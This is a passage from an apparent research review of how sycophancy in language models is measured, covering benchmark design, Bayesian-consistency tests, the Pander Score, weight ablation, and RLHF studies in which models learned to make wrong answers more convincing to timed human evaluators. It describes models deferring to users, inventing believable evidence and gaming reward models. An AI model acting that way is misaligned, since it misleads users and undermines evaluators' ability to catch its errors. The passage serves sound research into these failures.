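Naming an answer doubled the share of right answers that Llama lost, so the effect is not just a product of the definition. But for Qwen3-4B on multiple choice, regressive flips stayed at 1% to 2%, and the whole naming effect came from accepting corrections. These results support Gupta and colleagues' recommendation to report regressive flips and accepted corrections separately.

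Signal detection also helps interpret the timing effect. If we treat the corrections in the table as hits and the lost answers as false alarms, Llama's d′ was about 1.5 when the named objection came after its answer and 1.4 when it came before. The criterion rose from about −1.0 to 0.1. Llama became less likely to follow any objection, but no better at distinguishing correct objections from incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-3B did get better at this, with a d′ of 0.9 when the objection came after its answer and 1.6 when it came before.

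The audit also found a problem with where formatting instructions are placed. Automatic grading works best if the model answers in a fixed format, so benchmark prompts may include an instruction to reply with a single letter. When the researchers moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B gave way 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. Moving the instruction could therefore change how two models compare on a benchmark. The difference between the models was significant when the researchers corrected for their main tests only, but not when they corrected for all 41 comparisons in the paper.

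The two versions of that instruction also differed slightly in wording. In a cleaner test with free-form questions, the researchers moved SycEval's own instruction without rewording it. Llama's follow rate fell by 5.1 points, and its regressive flip rate fell from 54.7% to 42.8%. Qwen3-4B's follow rate didn't change measurably.

All three models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know how much of SycEval's original gap came from naming, because Fanous and colleagues tested different, proprietary models and averaged over all four strengths. But the audit shows that SycEval's comparison can't establish an effect of timing.

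### Different wording, different score

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, measured this kind of sensitivity by presenting situations from ELEPHANT in eight ways each. One version was neutral. Others made the user sound confident, unsure, distressed or eager for reassurance, or mentioned that other people agreed. One presented a counter-framing, and the last told the model to judge independently. Each reply was labeled 1 or 0 for whether it was sycophantic.

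Their *Sycophancy Prompt Sensitivity Score* is the share of pairs of versions that received different labels. Eight versions make 28 pairs. If m of the eight replies are sycophantic, then m(8 − m) pairs differ, so

$$\text{SPSS} = \frac{m(8-m)}{28}.$$

A model that is sycophantic in all eight versions scores 0, the same as one that never is. A model that is sycophantic in four of them gets the maximum score of about 0.57. The score therefore has to be reported with the sycophancy rate under the neutral prompt, and Huang and colleagues report both. Across nine open models, the two measures often diverged. Some models affirmed the user whatever the wording, while others had moderate rates under the neutral prompt but changed a lot with the user's tone.

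A high score isn't always bad. If a model is sycophantic until someone tells it to judge independently, its score rises from 0 to 0.25, even though the change is a useful improvement. Random variation also raises the score. The direction of the changes is more informative. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased sycophancy, while counter-framing and the instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it. These results don't show whether the replies became less accurate, because ELEPHANT's situations have no correct answers.

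Instructions from a developer can matter even more than the user's wording. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models in long conversations with a simulated user who applied pressure. When they told the models to put accuracy first, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. A score therefore means little without the prompt that produced it. The researchers chose scenarios that were hard for another model, so these rates don't estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use. With this instruction, the judge never found a model that failed to revise its view in light of new evidence, but the models ignored users' feelings more often.

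Longer interactions give a model more chances to change its answer. Jittham asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated, then put them through some of the steps AI agents use to work through a task over many turns. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers. When the user claimed the opposite of whatever the model had said, 15.5% to 34% changed, and average accuracy fell from 60.4% in a single turn to 54.2%. Accuracy fell less when the models instead listed reasons for and against their answer and then decided again.

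Jittham calls the user's contradiction "false pressure", but there were only two possible answers, so the user was right whenever the model had been wrong. On average, models gave up a right answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. The first figure is about three times the second partly because the models had more right answers to lose. For o3, the figures were 18.0% and 6.5%, but it had been right about 2.8 times as often as it was wrong, so it gave up the same share of its right and wrong answers, about one in four. Its d′ was zero, which means that it was no more likely to change its answer when the user was right. The other five models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

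These figures may be unreliable, because the flips imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, twice the reported 6.3. The experiment also involved no tools or planning, so it is better evidence about the effect of extra turns than about agents.

### Who grades the answers?

Multiple-choice answers can be graded by matching letters, but another model usually grades free-form answers. The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of SycEval with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and had two models grade the same answers. GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 conversations as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, but only 29 conversations were flagged by both.

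The researchers themselves read the 20 conversations that Gemini had flagged but their own judge had not. In nine, the model had correctly revised a wrong answer. In the other 11, it had kept a right answer, and Gemini had marked the reply wrong because its wording or format differed from the reference. A grader that looks at one reply at a time can easily misjudge a model that begins "You are partly right" and then rejects the user's claim.

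Grader errors do less harm in a comparison between two conditions, as long as they affect both equally. Gupta and colleagues checked this by having four people label 48 responses. Their grader agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with one another, and its errors were mostly in the same direction across conditions. Fanous and colleagues had used only 20 human labels for each dataset.

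Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed five common ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. This is a problem for benchmarks that claim to measure flattery and not just wrong answers. They suggest narrower terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for results without such a check. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, have since published a psychometrically validated measure. An answer key is enough to identify a regressive flip, in which a right answer becomes wrong, but it can't show that the model was trying to please.

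### What a sound test holds fixed

A good design uses each question as its own control. On a yes/no question, one simulated user claims that the answer is yes, and another, in a separate conversation, claims that it is no. The model therefore faces a true and a false claim on each question, and the true claims no longer fall mainly on the questions it finds hard. Comparing each result with the neutral answers shows how far the claim moved the model. A third conversation, in which the user only asks the model to reconsider, shows how often the model changes its answer without any claim.

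Everything else about the conversations should match. If one user names an answer, the other must name one too, at the same point and with the same confidence. Any formatting instruction should have the same wording and position. The same grader should assess all the replies without knowing which condition each came from. Each condition needs enough repeated answers to reveal changes that happen only some of the time.

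The two users must also offer equally strong reasons, or none at all. Otherwise the test can't separate deference to the user from a response to the argument, and changing an answer because of a good argument may be reasonable.

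## When is it reasonable for a model to move toward the user's view?

The supervisor in this section is again a user. A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees may be doing the right thing, because users often know something relevant. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the user says "no". If this user is right on 70% of such questions, and for reasons unrelated to the model's, the objection multiplies the odds by 3/7. They fall to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%, so the model should be less sure but still answer "yes". If the user is right on 90% of such questions, the probability of "yes" falls to 31% and the model should switch to "no".

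The reliable user will still be wrong one time in ten. A model that switches to the user's answer in such a case makes a regressive flip, but it has reasoned well. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, whether or not the new answer is correct. Anyone applying this standard must still decide how much support a bare opinion provides. That question matters most for factual claims, but researchers have also used the word "sycophancy" for excessive praise and for withholding criticism, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*

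### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, look for sycophancy without using correct answers. They ask a model for several probabilities and check whether these fit together. Suppose the model has read part of a negotiation. X is the outcome "they reach a deal", and E is a piece of evidence, such as "the seller has lowered the price". In separate prompts, the model estimates:

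- the *prior*, P(X), how likely a deal is before the evidence;
- the *likelihoods*, P(E | X) and P(E | not X), how likely the price cut is if a deal is coming and if it isn't;
- the *posterior*, P(X | E), how likely a deal is given the price cut.

Bayes' rule calculates what the posterior should be from the other three numbers. If the prior is 0.5 and the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.4, it should be

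$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.4\times 0.5}\approx 0.67.$$

The experimenters ask for the posterior under three conditions. The neutral prompt mentions nobody's opinion. The third-party prompt adds that someone with a common first name believes there will be a deal, and the user prompt replaces that name with "I". Suppose the model answers 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85:

| Condition | Stated posterior | Log-odds | Distance from 0.67 |
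|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.03 |
| Third party | 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.08 |
| User | 0.85 | 1.735 | 0.18 |

The *log-odds* of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). On this scale, equal steps correspond to equally strong evidence, so moving from 0.95 to 0.99 takes much stronger evidence than moving from 0.50 to 0.54. The total shift in the example is 1.735 − 0.847 = 0.888. Of this, 0.252 occurs no matter who holds the opinion, and the remaining 0.636 is specific to the user.

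The last column measures how far the model departs from its own Bayesian posterior. Atwell and colleagues combine these distances over many items into a root-mean-square error and calculate how much it changes when the user speaks. Here the error rises by 0.15.

They tested six models, the newest being Claude Haiku 4.5, on forecasting how conversations would end, judging the morality of actions, and judging whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. All six moved further for the user than for the third party. The user-specific shift was 1.163 for Llama 3.2 1B, enough to move a belief from 50% to 76%, but only 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move it to 52%. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.398 in total, but 0.323 of that also appeared in the third-party condition, so comparing only neutral and user prompts would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy.

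The effect on Bayesian error was mixed. When Atwell and colleagues asked each question once, error rose significantly only for the two Llama models. When they asked five times, it fell significantly for Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. A user's opinion can reduce error when the model would otherwise react too little to the evidence. If the model's estimate in the example had been 0.55 in the neutral condition and 0.65 after the user spoke, it would have moved closer to the correct answer of 0.67. The researchers call this a *compensatory distortion*, because the model gets closer to the right number for a bad reason.

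They also report that error rises when a model has already overreacted to the evidence and the user pushes it further. This follows from how they selected the cases, since a belief that starts above the Bayesian posterior and moves up must end further from it. The overall changes are more informative because they could have been increases or decreases.

A more basic problem with using 0.67 as the standard is that it accounts for the price cut but not for the user's opinion, which Atwell and colleagues agree a rational agent should treat as evidence. If the user is right about such negotiations 74% of the time, independently of the price cut, Bayes' rule gives 0.85, the same probability the model gave. Because the method doesn't measure how reliable the model thinks the user is, it counts even a justified response to the opinion as error.

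The third-party comparison avoids part of this problem because it gives the user's opinion about as much weight as a stranger's. This is a sensible default for moral judgments, but a user in a negotiation may know much more than a stranger. The third-party condition may also contain some deference to the user. Atwell and colleagues expected this because a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it.

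Their attempt to train away sycophancy shows why the two shifts should be reported separately. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to give the same posterior in all three conditions, using the neutral answers that best fitted Bayes' rule. The user-specific shift fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the third-party shift rose from about zero to 0.657, so the total fell only from 1.161 to 0.776. When the researchers asked each question five times, the total rose from 0.505 to 0.774.

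### Measuring how closely replies follow the user

Asking a model for probabilities makes the arithmetic easy, but users usually see phrases like "there is some evidence for this" instead. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how the support expressed in ordinary replies changes with what the user seems to believe.

The study used 349 claims on subjects such as nutrition, history, politics and the paranormal. For each claim, two models wrote about 32 realistic messages from users who ranged from skeptical to convinced. The tested model saw only the message. Two judge models then estimated how strongly the user seemed to believe the claim, and separately how strongly the reply supported it. To score the reply, the judges estimated what someone who sincerely gave it would consider a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A price of 30 cents means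 the reply expresses a probability of 0.3.

With v as the user's apparent probability and c as the one expressed in the reply, Botas and colleagues fit a line for each claim p:

$$\operatorname{logit}(c)=\alpha_p+\beta_p\,\operatorname{logit}(v)+\varepsilon.$$

"Logit" means log-odds, and ε is the variation the line doesn't explain. The intercept α<sub>p</sub> accounts for the model's usual view of the claim, so a model that always rejects a flat Earth isn't penalized for disagreeing with believers. The slope β<sub>p</sub> measures how much the reply changes with the user's view. The Pander Score is the average slope, weighted by the number of usable messages for each claim and multiplied by 100.

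A score of 20 therefore means that the reply moves a fifth as far as the user does, in log-odds. In probabilities, the size of the movement depends on where the model starts:

| User's apparent belief | Reply, if the model is at 50% with a neutral user | Reply, if the model is at 90% with a neutral user |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 61% | 93% |

In the last column, the model supports the claim whoever asks, but it gives skeptics a weaker endorsement than believers. The score reflects this difference, which a test that only counts changes of side would miss.

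#### Keeping real evidence out

A reply should change if the user supplies new facts. Botas and colleagues chose claims about which a user is unlikely to know anything that the model doesn't, and told the models writing the messages not to include new evidence. Two judges checked every message for information or reasoning that was new, credible and important enough to change a well-informed model's view. Botas and colleagues dropped a message from the score if either judge found any.

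This treats a bare opinion as no evidence at all. That is nearly right for a much-studied question, such as whether social media harms teenagers, because one more stranger's opinion adds almost nothing to what a model has read. It would be a poor assumption about the user's own symptoms or workplace, so the choice of claims matters a lot.

It is hard to tell how well the check works. The judges flagged only 1.6% of the messages. When human raters and the judges reviewed the same 77 messages, the judges flagged one and the raters flagged five different ones. The researchers consider this comparison uninformative because the raters found the task confusing and there was so little evidence to find.

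The judgments of belief have better support. Botas and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice on 100 claims whose probable range they could set in advance, from "the Sun orbits the Earth" to "the Earth orbits the Sun", and the typical reply fell in the expected range 96.5% of the time. When judges scored the same replies against a claim and its negation, the sum of the two probabilities was only 0.029 away from 1 on average. The judges' scores also correlated with the median human rating, at 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for users' messages. These correlations exclude the many raters who failed attention checks. In the study of replies, raters completed 71% of their annotations faster than the estimated reading time.

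The models' rankings are more reliable than their scores. Replacing the judges reversed no statistically significant difference between models. But one of the two judges, used alone, scored every model 6 to 34 points higher on instructions than the other did. Changing which model wrote the messages also shifted the conversational scores by 8 to 22 points. A model that scores 20 on this test could therefore easily score 10 or 30 with a different set of messages.

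#### Conversations and instructions

Botas and colleagues report separate scores for conversational messages, in which the user usually wants an answer, and instructional ones, in which the user assigns a task. They tested 18 models. The August 2026 leaderboard gives these scores for one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
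| Inkling | 18 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models scored higher on instructions. A model with a score of 70 that would express 50% to a neutral user expresses 18% to a user at 10% and 82% to a user at 90%.

Going along with a premise is often the right way to do a task. A student who asks for debating points in favor of school uniforms doesn't need caveats about whether uniforms are a good idea. Botas and colleagues therefore kept only the messages for which two further judges were at least 90% certain that the truth mattered. In their example, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. If the model's assessment of the symptoms contradicts the doctor's, its response should include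 that disagreement.

A model can correct a user's false claim without refusing the request. In one test, a user asked for signage that included an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the statistic, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the signage with a corrected figure.

Some of the rise may still come from the form of the reply. A report drafted for a doctor's signature naturally expresses the doctor's confidence, so a judge asked what the report's author believes may have trouble telling the model's beliefs from the doctor's. The filter removes cases where this is harmless, but it doesn't show whether a model that wrote the report would have endorsed the same claim in conversation. The distinction may matter little to users, because the false premise ends up in the report either way.

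A model can also have an average score near zero while still depending on the user's view, because deference on some subjects can cancel out movement away from the user on others. Claude Fable 5's conversational score was 1 overall, but 17 on moral claims, 11 on paranormal claims, −8 on contested social science and −6 on nutrition. A negative score means that the model's support for a claim falls as the user's belief in it rises, perhaps because the model is correcting for the user's view.

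### Does the model want approval, or does it overrate claims?

Neither measure explains why a model moves. The usual explanation is that training teaches models to seek approval. Fanous and colleagues write that models may give up truthfulness to appeal to human preferences. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that affirm their views, and reward models do too. Training on these ratings therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Some researchers call the result *social reward hacking*, since the model earns a high rating by pleasing people instead of answering well.

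Shapira and colleagues think this puts too much emphasis on the user. Models change their answers in response to all kinds of information in a prompt, such as a document or a correction to an outdated fact. The researchers call this *in-context updating*. In their account, sycophancy about facts happens when this generally useful process gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

They tested the idea on two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, and on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, using multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a sentence in favor of a wrong answer and changed only who it was attributed to. The models changed their answers far more often for experts, textbooks and groups of independent sources than for users. They also followed a source more often as its accuracy, as stated in the prompt, rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the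 user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

The models followed a textbook more often than the user, which suggests that users' approval wasn't all that mattered. But they also followed a bare claim more often when the user believed it than when the user attributed it to a friend, which matches Atwell and colleagues' result on different models. This extra influence doesn't necessarily come from a wish to please. Someone who reports a friend's answer may doubt it, while someone who says "I think it's B" has at least considered the question and chosen B.

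#### When the user can't see the answer

People who flatter their boss tend to stop when the boss leaves the room. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models do the same by telling them who would see their answers. In one condition, the user would see the answer and could reply. In the other, only an independent grader would see it, and the user would never find out. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

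The user's false claim pulled the models toward the wrong answer by a similar amount in both conditions. This result would be hard to interpret if the models had ignored the instructions about the audience, so the researchers added a second decision to the same prompt to check that the models could use this information. Choosing RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, while choosing SAFE earned a fixed number regardless. In some versions, the better choice depended on the audience. The researchers also asked the models directly who would see the response.

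The result is good evidence against the version of the approval-seeking view in which a model works out who is watching and agrees to please them. It is much weaker evidence against the version in which the model learns to agree during training. A model that earned high ratings for agreeing may have learned simply to agree, and that habit would persist when nobody is watching. Telling the model in both conditions that only correctness counts may also have removed some of the incentive to please the visible user. Shapira and colleagues don't deny that training on ratings rewards agreement, and they present their account as a refinement of that research.

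Some of their other results fit the updating account less well. They tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with messages in which the user only hoped for an answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B". Such a hope is no evidence that B is correct. Yet Llama gave up 57.7% of its right answers in response to these messages, almost the same as the 57.4% it gave up in response to ordinary claims and doubts. Qwen gave up 73.6% in response to hopes and 51.3% in response to claims and doubts.

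The two sets of messages weren't perfectly matched, and the models may have read "please let it be B" as an instruction to answer B. But following an instruction to give a false answer is closer to accommodating the user than to weighing evidence. Running these messages on the four larger models, with and without the private grader, would better distinguish the two accounts.

### Resisting users and resisting good evidence

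The updating account would explain why models that resist users also tend to resist reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues measured this with questions split evenly between those the model initially got right, where the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and those it initially got wrong, where the prompt suggested the right one.

| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a reliable source's suggestion |
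|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 if we test only users' suggestions, but it also resisted about three quarters of the suggestions from sources such as experts and textbooks, half of which were correct. It followed these sources only 6 points more often than it followed users, compared with 20 points for Sonnet 5. If we apply the sensitivity formula from signal detection, with the source's rate as hits and the user's as false alarms, Opus 5 gets about 0.2 and Sonnet 5 about 1.3. By this measure, Sonnet 5 distinguishes better between a reliable source and a bare opinion, even though it gives in to users far too often. Because each rate combines right and wrong suggestions, the measure can't show which model was better at recognizing the truth.

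A model may resist all suggestions because it is more confident in its answers, which would produce this pattern without any shared process. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after simple treatments for sycophancy. An instruction that warned only about deferring to the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources. Across treatments, the reductions in deference to users and in responsiveness to reliable sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four larger models and 0.90 for the open ones. One such instruction cut Llama's flips in response to ordinary claims and doubts from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also lowered Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 57.0% to 35.9%.

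#### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

The researchers then looked for the cause inside the two open models. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and these models have billions of them. The experiment had three steps:

1. Collect 512 examples in which the model gave way to a user, and estimate how much setting each weight to zero would make those answers less likely. For a weight w and a loss ℓ, the change in loss is roughly −w · ∂ℓ/∂w.
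2. Exclude the weights that matter most for answering neutral questions and following ordinary instructions.
3. Set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero and test the model on new questions.

When a user challenged an answer, the share of right answers that Llama gave up fell from 84.7% to 48.6%, and Qwen's fell from 38.1% to 14.8%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The models' general abilities changed little, but they also moved less toward reliable sources, even though no such sources had appeared in the examples used to choose the weights. The table shows how far each claim moved the model toward the suggested answer, in log-odds:

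| | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The operation reduced Llama's movement toward the user's wrong answers by 35% and its movement toward the source's right answers by 53%, a bad result because it removed more of the useful behavior than of the harmful behavior. The result was better for Qwen, with reductions of 42% and 25% respectively. Reducing sycophancy evidently removes more useful behavior in some models than in others.

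Shapira and colleagues also repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights it selected had also been selected in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Sycophancy and the response to reliable sources therefore seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights, so a method might be able to reduce the first and preserve the second. None of the treatments the researchers tried did this.

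The link may not extend beyond factual questions. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on ELEPHANT's measures of social sycophancy, so those behaviors may have different causes.

### A stubborn model can score perfectly

Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to the false claim that the cost of installing a new machine is an everyday expense, and gives every user that answer. Its replies don't depend on the user, so its Pander Score is 0, the ideal result, and its user-specific shift in BASIL is also 0. If its prior and likelihoods are consistent with its answer, its Bayesian error is 0 as well, because Bayes' rule only requires a model's probabilities to be consistent with one another.

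These methods detect dependence on the user rather than error, so they are useful where nobody knows the answer. This is why Atwell and colleagues can study moral judgments. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid model could do well on their test, and they warn against using their scores to judge which claims are true.

Depending on the user's view can make a model more accurate. If a model is right on 60% of yes/no questions by itself and its users are right on 80%, always repeating the user's answer would raise its accuracy to 80%. Its Pander Score would then be near 100, while a copy that ignored its users would score 0 and be right on only 60%. If the users were right on 40% of questions, always agreeing would lower the model's accuracy to 40%, with the same Pander Score. We can tell which situation the model is in only if we have trusted labels for some of the questions.

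## Does training on human approval make models more convincing without making them more correct?

In this section, the supervisor is a person who rates a model's answers during training, or a reward model that has learned to predict such ratings. Raters can only reward an answer for looking right to them. If looking right is easier to learn than being right, training on ratings could make a model more persuasive without making it correct more often.

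### From ratings to a training signal

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF:

1. People rate or compare a model's answers to a set of prompts.
2. A reward model learns to predict those judgments, so that it can score any new answer.
3. The model writes more answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

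The last step trains the model using only the reward model's scores. These scores can differ from the truth because the raters misjudged some answers or because the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgments.

If we know the correct answers, four numbers show what the training did:

- *correctness*: the share of the model's answers that are right;
- *approval rate*: the share that human evaluators accept as right;
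- *evaluator error rate*: the share that evaluators misjudge, in either direction;
- *evaluator false positive rate*: of the wrong answers, the share that evaluators accept.

Suppose evaluators check 100 answers from a model before RLHF and 100 after it, and 50 are right each time. Before RLHF, they accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After RLHF, they accept 41 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones.

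| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 73% |
| Evaluator error rate | 30% | 41% |
| Evaluator false positive rate | 40% | 64% |

Approval exceeds correctness by the share of answers that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are right but rejected. After training, this difference was 32 − 9, or 23 points. Agreement and accuracy were related in the same way. A developer who saw only approval would report a 13-point improvement even though the model hadn't improved.

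### An experiment with timed judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with paid evaluators on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote Python programs, each of which counted as correct if it passed all its benchmark tests, 34 on average.

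The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

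They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

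| | Change in approval | Evaluator error rate | Evaluator false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. These rates cover only items that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which items were wrong can't explain the increase.

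The other columns show which kinds of evaluator error increased. If correctness stayed the same, almost all the extra errors in programming were wrong programs that evaluators accepted. With the task-specific reward, about 11 of the 15.6 extra points came from accepting wrong answers and about 5 from rejecting right ones. So the training also made some correct answers harder to recognize, or at least left evaluators less sure of them, since the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

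Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Their comments suggest that the errors had become harder to spot. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one's inventions were more believable, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests an evaluator wrote. One was accepted despite passing only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but usually would have failed the evaluator's first test.

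As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. The control can't show whether those rewards were flawed in the same way as ordinary human ratings, and that question was later disputed.

### A reward model that never saw the story

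In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report that they set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to about 480 before passing them to the model. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question.

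The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right, only whether the argument sounded like ones people tend to accept. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the answer either. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The score rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

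They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work also lacked access to the full story. The original team considers the missing information part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in that earlier work had other help checking arguments, and that the original paper mentioned neither the shortened passages nor the missing story.

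The reply is somewhat persuasive for tasks that no human can check. But the worry in those tasks is that the model has the answer and the supervisor doesn't. In the original experiment, usually neither had it, so the model had little to gain by being truthful. Neither team ran a closer test, in which the model would get the full story and the reward model would not.

The reanalysis also leaves some of its own claims unsettled. In another run, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened passages and the reward model that was not given the story, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that the missing text matters a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the original pattern. They also defined reward hacking as a rising score with falling accuracy, but the original claim was the weaker one that approval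 rises while correctness stays about the same.

More importantly, nobody showed the repaired model's answers to human evaluators. The team also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model or on programming, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Each repaired run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the team's budget was small.

A model can become more accurate while its mistakes become more convincing. The repaired model was still wrong on 28% of questions. If evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after, as in the original study, they would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and about 20 after. Although each mistake would be harder to catch, evaluators would accept fewer of them overall, which is an improvement for many purposes.

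The human results still show that a model can learn to make attentive people accept more of its wrong answers, even when its reward comes from a proxy for their judgment. They are poor evidence of how often this happens when RLHF is done well.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds separate evidence by measuring misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace setting, all four kinds of misleading language it counted became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller increases in unverified claims and in true statements that mislead. A response can contain any of these without giving a wrong answer, so the result concerns candor more than correctness.

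### What do raters reward?

A rater may approve a false answer because it is persuasive or because it agrees with what someone already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of the second reason in data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression on these features correctly predicted which response the human rater had preferred in 71.3% of new pairs, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

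Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted approval. But no feature changed the probability of approval by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. The analysis didn't separate true beliefs from false ones, so raters may sometimes have been right to reward agreement.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. A user stated one of them, and the reward model behind Claude 2 scored two replies, one that agreed and one that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing reply, which was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, the agreeing reply usually scored lower, although on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

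Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters, who had no internet access, were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no particular reason to want agreement. Their mistakes therefore show how hard it is to recognize a well-written falsehood.

Sharma and colleagues next checked what happens when a model optimizes for these scores. Sampling several replies and keeping the one with the highest score made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' misattributions and to praise arguments they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggested that earlier training had contributed too.

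### When a small preference grows

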